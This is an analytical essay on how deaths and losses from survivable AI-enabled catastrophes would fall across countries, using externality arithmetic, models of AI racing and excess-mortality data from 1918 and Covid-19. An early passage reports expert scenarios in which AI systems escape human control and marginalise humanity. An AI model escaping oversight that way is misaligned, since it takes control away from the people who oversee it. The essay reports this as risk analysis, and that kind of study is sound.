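# How the harms of survivable AI catastrophes would fall across countries

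## What is a survivable AI catastrophe, and what is the national-global gap?

A survivable AI catastrophe is a disaster that artificial intelligence causes or enables and that kills or impoverishes very many people but leaves humanity able to recover. Some writers call it a sub-extinction catastrophe. The term has no precise lower limit, but the smallest such events would be roughly the size of the Covid-19 pandemic or the 2008 financial crisis. The largest would kill a large part of the world's population.

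Some outcomes are hard to place in either category. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, discusses scenarios in which AI systems escape human control and people cannot regain it. Some experts think this could lead to humanity's extinction or marginalisation. Permanent marginalisation is not survivable in the sense used here, even if most people live through it, because nobody recovers from it. Other experts find such outcomes implausible because they expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

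Three kinds of survivable disaster matter most for who gets hurt. A pandemic could start after AI coached someone with little training through making a dangerous pathogen. In a cyberattack on infrastructure, AI could find flaws in the software behind power grids or hospitals and help attackers exploit them before anyone fixes them. In a financial crisis, many banks and traders could be relying on the same few AI models, so that one fault leads them all to make the same mistake at once.

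The evidence behind these cases is uneven. On biology, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, a model from the American company OpenAI, beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. They add that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures may still stop most novices. Their evidence on cyberattacks ends in December 2025, which is old for this field, but it already includes an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work. They have no section on financial crises. The closest they come is a passage on single points of failure, where they warn that a small number of models now underpins applications in finance, healthcare and education. The financial case therefore rests more on inference than the other two.

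### Host countries

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A host country is one where frontier developers are based and whose government can regulate them. In practice, the host countries are the United States and China. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 UN-appointed experts, reports that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. It also reports that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier", so the model counts probably understate how concentrated frontier development is.

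In an interview in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chairs the UN's talks on AI governance, said that frontier developers are basically in two countries and that this leaves the others "with a lot of questions".

Other governments have some power over these companies. The European Union can set conditions for selling AI in its market. A few places outside the two host countries are home to firms that dominate steps in the chip supply chain, such as ASML in the Netherlands, which makes lithography machines, and TSMC, which makes chips in East Asia. But a host government has more power, because it can regulate how a company trains a model and what the company does with systems it never sells. Regulating unsold systems matters because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, leading developers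 have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public.

According to the United Nations panel, private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. So a host government's decision is usually whether to let a company go ahead, and on what terms.

### Externalities and harm shares

An externality is a cost that one party's decision imposes on others, as when a factory pollutes a river and the towns downstream pay to clean the water. The AI Safety Fundamentals team applies this idea to AI in an undated introduction to AI governance. It argues that whoever cuts corners to deploy advanced AI first stands to receive all of the potential benefits while bearing only a small fraction of the added global risk.

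A good part of AI's benefit also crosses borders, so "all" is too strong. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations panel, and well over half of them must live outside the United States, whose whole population is about 340 million. The argument is stronger on harms. Bengio and colleagues observe that companies have weak reasons to spend money preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many of these harms fall on third parties.

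That is an externality between a company and everybody else. A government can correct much of it at home through liability law, fines or licences, and has a motive to, because the victims are its own citizens. The motive is much weaker when the victims live abroad and cannot vote. A host government could regulate its developers perfectly for its own country and still allow a great deal of risk to foreigners.

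The amount of risk depends on the harm share, which is the fraction of a disaster's worldwide harm that falls on one country. This fraction changes depending on whether we count deaths or convert deaths into money and add them to the economic damage.

Analysts usually make the conversion using the value of a statistical life, the sum per death avoided that governments use to value small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $50 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $5 million, and the measure would prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million. This is not the price of any particular person, but it does depend on what people can afford, so analysts who follow this method tend to use lower values for poorer countries.

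The choice of unit can greatly change a country's share of the harm. Suppose a disaster kills one million people in a rich country, where the value of a statistical life is $10 million, and nine million in a poor one, where it is $1 million. The rich country's share of the harm is 10% if measured in deaths, but about 53% ($10 trillion of $19 trillion) if measured in money. Any claim that a host country would bear only a little of the harm therefore needs a unit.

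The national-global gap is the difference between the harm to the whole world and the harm a national government counts when it considers only its own people. If the rich country in the example were the host, the gap in deaths would be nine million.

The claim under test is that extinction would hit every country fully, including the host country, while a survivable catastrophe may do most of its harm elsewhere. A government that counts only harm to its own people would then have much less reason to prevent a survivable catastrophe.

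The national-global gap exists even for extinction, because most of the victims would live outside any one host country. But a host government might expect, correctly or not, that its own people would fare better than others in a survivable catastrophe, which it could not expect in an extinction.

### What decides a country's losses

Whether it would be right depends on whether the hazard reaches the country, how many people or assets are exposed to it, how fragile they are, and how well the country can respond. This breakdown is common in the study of natural disasters and applies fairly easily to the three AI cases.

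| | Pandemic | Attack on infrastructure | Financial crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reach** | Travellers bring the infection in | Local grids, hospitals or banks run the software under attack | Local banks hold the failing assets, or lend to firms that do |
| **Exposure** | People without immunity | Services that stop when computers stop | Savings and jobs that depend on world markets |
| **Fragility** | Old age, poor health, crowded housing | Unrepaired software, no way to work by hand | Heavy debts, thin reserves |
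| **Response** | Hospitals, vaccines, money to support people at home | Engineers, offline backups | A central bank and a budget able to absorb losses |

These factors combine more like a product than a sum. An infection that never reaches an island kills nobody there, even if its hospitals are poor, although the island may still lose trade and tourists.

These factors can also have opposite effects, which is why simple comparisons of rich and poor countries go wrong. The United Nations panel expects the global South to do badly on fragility and response because it relies on foreign software and has limited capacity to withstand or repair damage. The panel adds that AI models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so safeguards may be weaker in some places.

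Rich countries can also be more exposed than poor ones. A quarter of the world's population is still offline, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that more than 50% of people use AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% do across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. If a widely used model failed, or if attackers turned it against its users, the countries that use AI most would have the most to lose at first. Depending less on computers protects a poor country from some of the initial shock, but does little to protect it once food or fuel prices rise.

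Response is the factor that governments can change most directly. For pandemics, Bengio and colleagues list stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics, contact tracing, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. For cyberattacks, they list offline backups and networks that engineers can split into sections to contain the damage. Most of this costs money, which favours rich countries, but even in a rich country one failure can delay the whole response. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail. Bengio and colleagues concede that there is little concrete evidence on how well any of these measures would work against harms from AI.

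### Harm outside the country of origin

Bengio and colleagues briefly discuss harm that crosses borders. Companies build AI systems in one jurisdiction and customers use them in others, so the harm may occur in a country that had no part in building or training them. They argue that without strong international coordination, countries will find it harder to deal with cross-border externalities or with firms that relocate to escape strict rules. They also note drawbacks to coordination: slow negotiations, less national sovereignty and less room for governments to experiment.

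"Cross-border externalities" is very close to the national-global gap. But the passage establishes only that harm can occur abroad. It does not address how much would occur there, or whether the host country would suffer more or less than others. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues caution that risks may take different forms in different countries because adoption, infrastructure and institutions differ.

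The United Nations panel goes further, describing AI risks as "unevenly distributed across populations and countries" and mentioning alongside this the concentration of AI development and wealth in a few places. It also calls the global South disproportionately vulnerable to the misuse of AI. This is the closest either report comes to directly supporting the claim under test.

The evidence for the statement is weaker than it appears. In the panel's main passage on misuse in the global South, the only reference for it is a 2024 dataset of cultural stereotypes in several languages, which has little bearing on pandemics or power cuts. Most of the panel's concrete examples of uneven harm are everyday harms. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Sexualised deepfakes have used the images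 of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South. These harms are serious and fall far from the companies that build frontier models, but they don't by themselves show how deaths in a catastrophe would be distributed.

The two reports also do not independently confirm each other. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel repeatedly cites the safety report.

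Bengio and colleagues describe biological, cyber and cross-border risks but do not estimate deaths or losses by country, and neither does the UN panel. The panel lists AI-enabled pandemics among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, because the extent of the risk is poorly understood. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026). That report may supply some of the missing estimates, but the General Assembly restricted the panel to non-military matters, which excludes a pathogen that a state's weapons programme designed with AI.

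## Why can a survivable disaster widen the gap more than extinction does?

How much of a disaster's harm a host government counts, if it looks only at its own people, depends on two numbers.

A country's share of the world's harm depends on two numbers. Its population share, s, is the fraction of the world's people who live there. Its relative exposure, r, is its loss per person divided by the world average loss per person. If a disaster kills 1% of humanity, a country with r = 0.5 loses 0.5% of its people and a country with r = 2 loses 2%. The country's harm share is s × r, so the world's harm is 1/(s × r) times the country's own.

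The United States has about 340 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, so its share of world population, s, is about 4.1%. If we measure harm in deaths, r equals 1 for every country in an extinction, so the world's loss would be about 24 times the American loss. China has about 1.4 billion people, so the world's loss would be about 6 times China's.

A ratio of 24 is already large, and the imbalance is far greater for a single person. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes someone deciding whether to deploy the largest AI model so far, who sees a 1% chance that it is the dangerous one. Cancelling the project would badly damage their career, and a 1% risk to humanity's future may not seem enough to outweigh that.

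In a survivable disaster, unlike in extinction, r can vary. If Americans suffered a quarter of the average loss per person, the ratio would rise from 24 to 96. If they suffered twice the average, it would fall to 12.

These figures are ratios. In absolute terms, the national-global gap is the number of foreign deaths, which is always largest for extinction. For the United States, it is about 7.9 billion, compared with 48 million in a pandemic that kills 50 million people. The absolute gap also barely changes with r; in that pandemic, it would be 49 million at r = 0.25 and 46 million at r = 2. The ratio is a better guide to what a government will do, because a government that considers only its own people weighs their losses against their gains. Halving the American losses halves its reason for caution, even though the number of foreign deaths hardly changes.

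### Exposure averages out to 1

The harm shares of all countries add up to 1. Each harm share is s × r, so the population-weighted average of r across countries is always 1, however unevenly a disaster's harm is spread.

So if one country is less exposed than average, others must be more exposed. Suppose the world has two countries, a small one with 20% of the people and a large one with 80%. If the small country has r = 0.5, the large one must have r = 1.125. Compared with an even disaster, the small country's ratio doubles from 5 to 10, while the large country's falls from 1.25 to 1.11. This gives the small country's government less reason to care about the disaster and the large country's government slightly more.

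Uneven harm moves sheltered governments' interests away from the world's and exposed governments' interests towards them. The claim that it separates national interests from global ones therefore also requires that the sheltered governments be the ones that decide about frontier AI. The United States and China together have about 21% of the world's people. If both had r = 0.25, everybody else would average about 1.2, and the unevenness would widen the gap for the governments making the decisions. If both had r = 2, a survivable disaster would align the host countries' interests with the world's better than extinction does. The two could also differ, which would leave one host government much more worried than the other.

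### A hypothetical project

Suppose an American company wants to pursue an AI project worth $2 trillion to the United States and $4 trillion to the world, including the United States. These figures are invented. The project might cause a disaster, and each life lost counts as $10 million wherever the person lives. The project is worth doing if its benefit exceeds the probability of disaster multiplied by the loss, so the highest acceptable probability is the benefit divided by the loss. Using a lower value for lives in poorer countries would raise the probability acceptable to the world, and so narrow its disagreement with the United States.

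Extinction would kill 340 million people in the United States, a loss of $3,400 trillion at $10 million per life. Dividing the country's $2 trillion gain by that loss gives 0.059%, the highest extinction risk at which going ahead would still benefit the United States. The world would lose $82,000 trillion, and its limit is 0.005%. If the true risk lies between the two limits, going ahead benefits the United States, but the world as a whole loses more than it gains.

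If the danger is instead a pandemic that kills 50 million people, the world would lose $500 trillion and should accept a risk of up to 0.8%. The American limit depends on r.

| Disaster | American loss | World loss | Host accepts up to | World accepts up to | Host's limit divided by world's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (r = 1) | $3,400 trillion | $82,000 trillion | 0.059% | 0.005% | 12 |
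| Pandemic, r = 1 | $20.7 trillion | $500 trillion | 9.6% | 0.8% | 12 |
| Pandemic, r = 0.25 | $5.2 trillion | $500 trillion | 39% | 0.8% | 48 |
| Pandemic, r = 2 | $41.5 trillion | $500 trillion | 4.8% | 0.8% | 6 |

Lower severity widens the range of disagreement in percentage points even when harm is perfectly even, so its effect is separate from that of uneven harm. The range is about 0.05 percentage points for extinction and almost 9 for the pandemic with r = 1. The American share of the deaths is the same in both, but the pandemic kills 1/164 as many people. Both limits are therefore 164 times higher, which widens the distance between them.

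Only relative exposure, r, changes the ratio between the host's limit and the world's. When r = 1, the ratio is 12 rather than 24 because the host gets half of the benefit. At r = 0.25, the host will accept a risk 48 times as high as the world should, and at r = 2, only 6 times as high.

Which effect matters more depends on how risky real projects are. If their risks were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the gap in percentage points would matter, and almost any survivable disaster would produce more disagreement than extinction, even one in which Americans suffered twice the average harm. If the risks were instead spread evenly over orders of magnitude, with as many projects between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 1% and 10%, the ratio would matter, and a survivable disaster would produce more disagreement than extinction only if it spared the host country.

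A survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, cited in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), gives a rough idea of the scale. The median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. That estimate is for AI as a whole, not any one project, but it is around a hundred times higher than the host's limit for extinction. Both the world and a purely selfish American government would turn the project down if they believed the extinction risk was even 1%. At a 5% risk of the pandemic, the world would refuse, but the United States would go ahead at r = 1 or r = 0.25 and stop only at r = 2.

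This is probably the best version of the idea that extinction aligns countries' interests. Even in an extinction, the host country counts only a twenty-fourth of the deaths, but that is enough to make it refuse.

The argument depends on the size of the benefits. A government that expected AI to transform the economy might multiply both benefits by 100, which would raise the limits for extinction to 5.9% for the host and 0.5% for the world. The experts' 5% would then fall between the two limits, where the host and the world disagree. Jones also mentions his earlier work, which found that fairly large extinction risks can be worth taking if AI reduces deaths from other causes.

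Other changes to the example matter less. If the disaster also destroyed the project's benefits, the sheltered host's limit would fall from 39% to about 28%. If the pandemic were smaller, the host's limit would rise and eventually disappear. At r = 0.25, the United States would gain overall even from a project certain to kill 19 million people, because only about 200,000 of them would be American. The world would lose overall from any project certain to kill more than 400,000 people. For the host to be as cautious as the world, r would have to be 12, which in the original pandemic means that half of the 50 million dead would be American, so a country can suffer badly and still have too little reason for restraint.

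The example counts only people alive today. In his *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (Australian Treasury, 2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, argues that extinction differs in kind from ordinary disasters. After a war or depression reduces output, people rebuild. Extinction permanently ends consumption and wellbeing, so the loss includes everything that would have followed. People not yet born also can't vote, buy insurance or sue.

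If the lives of future people count, extinction opens a second gap, between their interests and those of today's governments, that a survivable disaster mostly doesn't. That gap could be far larger than 24 to 1, and it counts against the claim that survivable disasters separate interests more. But the claim is about divisions between countries, so someone who gives great weight to future generations could accept it and still think that governments neglect extinction more.

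### What a country's own citizens would justify

Even if a government counts only one twenty-fourth of the harm, that may be enough to justify acting. Shulman and Thornley calculate what the United States should spend if it considers only American lives in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next 100 years: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Together these make a risk of about 17% for the century, or 1.85% for a decade. They then assume that everyone is equally likely to die, which means r = 1. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so if such a catastrophe happens, an American's chance of dying in it is at least five ninths. Multiplying this by the 1.85% risk gives an American about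 a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe over the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley next consider a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They project that it would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save an average of 181,500 lives among 330 million Americans. At $7 million each, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Later benefits count for less in this kind of analysis, so they discount the total by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion.

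So the package passes, even though most of these inputs are deliberately pessimistic. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. If they also use the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. The 0.1-point reduction is the least well-supported input. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine 1,000 versions of the world and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one of them. That judgement seems reasonable, but it isn't based on measurement.

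The assumption that everyone faces equal risk might not hold in a survivable disaster. The American benefit is proportional to r, so at r = 0.25 the $646 billion shrinks to about $160 billion and the package fails. It breaks even at r = 0.62. With the more generous inputs, it passes at any r above 0.05. The conclusion is therefore fairly safe for disasters on the scale that Shulman and Thornley have in mind, especially since it is hard to picture one country staying well sheltered while more than half of humanity dies. For a disaster that kills 1% of the world's population, a low r is easier to imagine and there are fewer deaths to begin with.

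The foreign benefits don't shrink in the same way. Lowering the risk of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives on average, about one in 27 of them American. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that would achieve the same reduction for $1 trillion. On their cautious assumptions, that is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the bill. The more sheltered a host country is, the more measures are worthwhile only if other countries share the cost. At r = 0.25, this is true even of the $400 billion package.

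In a footnote, they make another argument, which bears more directly on survivable disasters. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year to Americans, and the pandemic measures in the package cost less than that. Because the $16 trillion is an estimate of actual losses, the argument doesn't need any assumption about r. It is good evidence that a host country can have strong selfish reasons to prevent a disaster well short of extinction, provided that the next pandemic resembles Covid-19.

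Jones, an economist at Stanford, reaches an even higher figure by a different method. In his model, a typical person decides how much income to give up each year to reduce a one-time risk of death from AI. The answer depends on how well the spending works, how large the risk is and how much the rest of a life is worth. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average American consumption. If the risk is 1%, and spending 1% more lowers it by 0.01%, the person should spend roughly 1.8% of income (0.01 × 1% × 180).

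In his full calculation, Jones is more optimistic about what spending can do. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. When Jones ran the model 10 million times with different inputs, the best level averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was tiny or the spending achieved too little.

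Jones calls this calculation selfish because it gives no weight to future generations. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said the right amount to spend was at least 1% of American GDP, or over $310 billion a year, which he called "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

In a survivable disaster, the risk to a typical American is the world average multiplied by r, and Jones's results are very sensitive to this risk. A 10% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity gives the average person a 1% risk of death. If an American's risk is 2% (r = 2), Jones finds that the best level of spending is 23.2% of GDP. This falls to 15.8% for a 1% risk (r = 1) and 8.3% for a 0.5% risk (r = 0.5). Solving his equation for r = 0.25 gives only about 0.6%, and the answer reaches zero when r is slightly lower. The drop is steep because spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar saves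 more than a dollar's worth of American life.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask what a planner acting for the whole world would pay to avoid doom. Even at a 1% risk, the low end of expert estimates, this planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year. That is close to Jones's figures, even though the world has 24 times as much to lose as the United States. The figures are similar because they are percentages of income, and when everyone faces the same risk, the average American and the average human have similar reasons to make a sacrifice. A sacrifice by the whole world would still raise far more money than one by the United States.

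Leigh describes survival as a global public good because every country benefits if one country reduces the risk of extinction. Each government can therefore hope that another will pay. That is a serious obstacle, but all of these governments want the protection. A government that expects a disaster to happen mostly to other people has less reason to want protection, even before it considers who will pay.

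### When nobody knows whom the disaster will hit

The argument so far assumes that the host government knows r in advance, but usually it won't. A new pathogen might be most dangerous to old people, of whom rich countries have many, or to people who live far from a hospital. A government that can't tell which has to plan on its expected exposure. If it has no reason to think its country is more or less exposed than others, its best guess is the average, which is 1.

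That would undo much of the argument, because unevenness changes a government's incentives only if the government can foresee it. Suppose American officials think a pandemic that kills 50 million people is equally likely to turn out with r = 0.25 or r = 1.75. The mean is 1, so they should accept a risk of up to 9.6%, the same as if they knew the harm would be even. The harm will be very uneven in either case, but they don't know in which direction, so the unevenness doesn't change the risk they should accept.

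The objection is stronger if the largest disasters are also the most even. A government should give more weight to its exposure in large disasters, because they account for most of the expected deaths. Suppose two disasters are equally likely. One kills 10 million people and has r = 0.25, and the other kills a billion and has r = 0.9. The simple average of r is 0.58, but the average weighted by deaths is 0.89. A country that does well in most crises may therefore still have an expected exposure not far below 1. A government that fears the worst case more than it values the best one would be even more cautious.

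But governments do know how old their people are, how many vaccine factories they have and whether their central bank can borrow cheaply. These facts suggest whether r is above or below 1, though with a wide margin of error. Governments can also lower r before the disaster. Leigh argues that no country acting alone can fully protect itself from engineered pandemics or misaligned AI. He is very likely right, but partial protection can still give a country a different incentive from the rest of the world. Lowering r from 1 to 0.5, for example, doubles the ratio.

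Governments may also act on wrong estimates. Leigh points out that the true probability of extinction may be higher than policymakers' estimate, and the same is true of r. If officials believe that r is 0.25 when it is really 1, they will accept a pandemic risk of up to 39% when their own citizens' interests justify only 9.6%. Much of the apparent conflict between the host and the world then comes from this error, and better forecasts would reduce it. But if r really is 0.25, better forecasts would make the conflict worse, since a government that had cautiously assumed 1 would learn that it had less to fear.

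The objection therefore refutes the simplest form of the claim, that any uneven disaster makes countries' interests diverge. It leaves a narrower claim, that when host governments have reason to expect shelter, or think they do, survivable disasters make interests diverge more than extinction does.

### The developers' own stake

AI developers would die in an extinction along with everyone else, and they also stand to gain from better medicine and faster growth. Some conclude that developers' incentives are already fairly close to society's. On this view, developers who accept a risk that others would refuse mostly disagree with them about how large the risk is.

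The argument that developers will be restrained by fear for their own lives is more persuasive for extinction than for smaller disasters. In an extinction, a developer's chance of dying is 100%. In a pandemic that kills 50 million people, the average person's chance is 0.6%, and a developer's is 0.15% at r = 0.25. That fear restrains a developer much less in the second case, even though the pandemic would kill several times as many people as the official count for Covid-19.

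Developers also have an interest in protecting their companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. Each chooses how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm moves beyond what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows the further ahead it gets. If the risk is low, the only stable outcome is for both firms to race. At intermediate levels, they may either race or hold back, and if the risk is high enough, mutual racing is no longer stable. So self-interest alone can lead firms to hold back, without government involvement.

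The disaster they describe, however, permanently ends both firms' profits. Extinction would certainly do that, but a pandemic or a banking crisis on another continent might not, unless courts or regulators made the firms pay for it. To the firms, a high chance of a disaster they would survive as businesses is much like a low chance of one that would end them, and they race when the risk is low.

Competition weakens the objection even for extinction. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two rivals already in a race. If one waits, the other will deploy its system and create the same danger. Each rival therefore faces the same possible ruin whether it waits or deploys, so only the advantage of being first affects its choice. Tan concludes that making the catastrophe worse does not slow the race. He also notes that if ruin does an amount of harm D to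 each rival, the total harm to society is 2D. This is the gap formula with s equal to one half and r equal to 1.

Tan's result depends on strong assumptions, chiefly that the rival will certainly press on and that coming second is worth almost nothing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume instead that two states can still choose between racing and pausing. The size of the catastrophe matters in their model. They measure it as a multiple, C, of the value of winning safely, and assume that a winner who raced has a 15% chance of causing it. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and uncertainty about the technology is fairly low, their formulas imply that a state should pause if C exceeds about 1.6 when its rival is pausing, or about 8.9 when its rival is racing.

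Roussel and colleagues model the loss of control over a superintelligent system, so they treat C as a harm that both states suffer equally. In a survivable disaster, each state would have its own C, in proportion to its r. Suppose an evenly spread disaster would do each state harm equal to 4 times the value of winning. A mutual pause is then stable. But if one state has r = 0.25, its C falls to the value of winning, and it does better by racing even when its rival has stopped.

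What developers have asked for is also some evidence that their private interests differ from society's, because if the two matched, developers should have little wish for rules that slow everybody down together. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Industry leaders increasingly thought that a slowdown might be needed but that no company could risk slowing down alone (Axios 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). In September Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*), and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call (Murphy 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's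 Call to Slow AI Development*).

People who want a collective limit while they continue to compete are in roughly the position Tan describes. The evidence for this is ambiguous, because Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who suspect that government intervention would mainly protect established companies' profits, and because asking for a slowdown is easier than slowing down.

Even if developers did weigh all the danger to themselves, that danger would be similar to the danger facing other people who live where they do. An engineer in California relies on much the same hospitals, power grid and banks as other Californians. Amodei's list of risks includes cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption, and humanity would survive most forms of these. If the United States is sheltered from such disasters, its developers will mostly be sheltered too, and their personal stake will make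 them about as cautious as a government that counts only harm to Americans.

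## Which countries would lose the most lives in an AI-enabled pandemic?

India would probably lose the most lives in total. More than a sixth of humanity lives there, and both the influenza of 1918–20 and Covid-19 hit it hard. Death rates are harder to predict, especially for the United States. The American death rate would be among the lowest in the world if an AI-enabled pandemic followed the pattern of 1918, but about one and a half times the average if it followed that of Covid-19.

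Past pandemics are a reasonable guide because a pathogen made with AI's help would still need people to spread it. They are a poorer guide to where an outbreak would begin and which age groups it would kill.

### What the death records of 1918 imply

In *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2006) estimated how many people would have died if a flu as severe as that of 1918 had struck in 2004. They started with places that kept good death registers during the 1918 pandemic, which were 27 countries, 24 American states and 9 Indian provinces, according to *Study: 1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million* (CIDRAP News, 2006). For each place, they calculated excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without a pandemic.

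Death rates varied 31-fold, from 0.25% of the population in Wisconsin to 7.8% in India's Central Provinces and Berar. Income accounted for about half of the variation. A place with 10% more income per head had a death rate 9% to 10% lower, so doubling income went with roughly half the death rate. Latitude made no significant difference.

Murray and colleagues then applied this relationship to incomes in 2004. They projected 62 million deaths (range 51 to 81 million), 96% of them in the developing world. Sub-Saharan Africa had 29% of the projected deaths but only about 12% of the world's people, so its relative exposure, r, was about 2.5. East Asia had 19% of the deaths. China alone had about 20% of the world's people, so its r would be slightly below 1 even if all of East Asia's deaths were in China.

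The projection for the United States was 297,000 deaths, an r of about 0.1. More than 200 people would die worldwide for each American who died. If this is right, a severe pandemic very strongly supports the claim that survivable disasters separate a host country's interests from the world's.

This estimate is probably too low. The United States of 2004 was several times richer than any country in 1918, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, pointed out that the method makes death rates in rich countries three times lower than they were in 1918, which he called "perhaps a rather optimistic conclusion". The US Department of Health and Human Services expected 1.9 million American deaths in a similar pandemic, over six times as many as the projection. Using that number and leaving other countries unchanged raises the American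 r to about 0.65. That is probably too high, because the department's reasons for expecting more American deaths would presumably apply to other countries too.

Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota rejected the idea that rich countries would be spared at all, arguing that they depend on just-in-time deliveries, have almost no spare hospital capacity, and get about 80% of their medicines from abroad. Subsistence farmers might cope better with food shortages. Covid-19 later supported part of this argument. Leigh recalls that many rich countries lacked enough protective equipment and tests in early 2020. But their food and medicine supplies mostly held up, and it's unclear whether they would in a pandemic several times as deadly.

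The link between poverty and death from a severe infection is the part of the 1918 evidence that applies best to a future pandemic. Murray and colleagues attribute it to poor nutrition and living conditions, other illnesses and a lack of basic care, all of which remain common in poor countries. The size of the effect applies less well, because many victims in 1918 died of bacterial pneumonia, which antibiotics can now treat where people can get them.

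### Covid-19 gives a different ranking

Two large studies estimated excess deaths from Covid-19 in every country for 2020 and 2021. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky et al., 2022) gives a world total of 14.83 million, 2.74 times the number governments reported. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (COVID-19 Excess Mortality Collaborators, 2022) gives 18.2 million. The table shows r for four countries, based on reported deaths and on each set of estimates.

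| | Reported deaths | Excess deaths, Collaborators | Excess deaths, Msemburi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **India** | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| **China** | 0.005 | 0.005 | Below 0 (2020 only) |
| **Afghanistan** | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 (2020 only) |

The American figure is the most reliable of these, because the United States records nearly all deaths promptly and both groups estimate 1.5 even though their world totals differ by more than 3 million. This figure is about fifteen times the exposure implied by Murray and colleagues.

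China's figure is very low because its government kept the virus almost entirely out until late 2022. In 2020 China had fewer deaths than expected, according to Msemburi and colleagues' appendices. Most of its Covid deaths came after it lifted its controls, too late to be counted in either set of estimates. Independent studies put the full toll at one to two million, according to Wikipedia's *COVID-19 pandemic death rates by country*. Adding that many deaths to the world total for 2020 and 2021 would give China an r of about 0.35 to 0.65. The true figure must be lower, because people in other countries also kept dying after 2021. The pandemic therefore hit the other host country much harder than China.

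The figure for India is politically contentious. Its government reported 481,000 deaths, while Msemburi and colleagues estimated 4.74 million. India objected, and the World Health Organization added a note that the number was not India's official estimate, according to the South China Morning Post. The estimate uses death records from 17 of India's 36 states and territories and has a range of 3.31 to 6.45 million, so even its lower end is about seven times the official count. The dispute also affects the values of r for other countries, because r is relative to the world average. If India's official count were right, the American r would be about 2.1 instead of 1.5.

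Nobody knows how many people died in the COVID-19 pandemic in most of the poorest countries. Only 6 of the 47 countries in WHO's African region had monthly national data on deaths. A review, *Excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic in low-and lower-middle-income countries*, found only five studies from low-income countries. One measured the growth of burial grounds in part of Yemen, and another covered only newborns admitted to hospital in Uganda.

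Statistical models fill in the rest, sometimes crudely. The Collaborators gave Venezuela and Nicaragua the same death rate, which is also the average for their region, and gave North Korea the same rate as China. Msemburi and colleagues criticise the Collaborators' method as a series of steps without a coherent model, but their own estimate for Ethiopia in 2020 ranges from 23,000 fewer deaths than normal to 77,000 more. The table's figures for Afghanistan are about as uncertain, and are compatible with Afghans being either less exposed than average or roughly twice as exposed.

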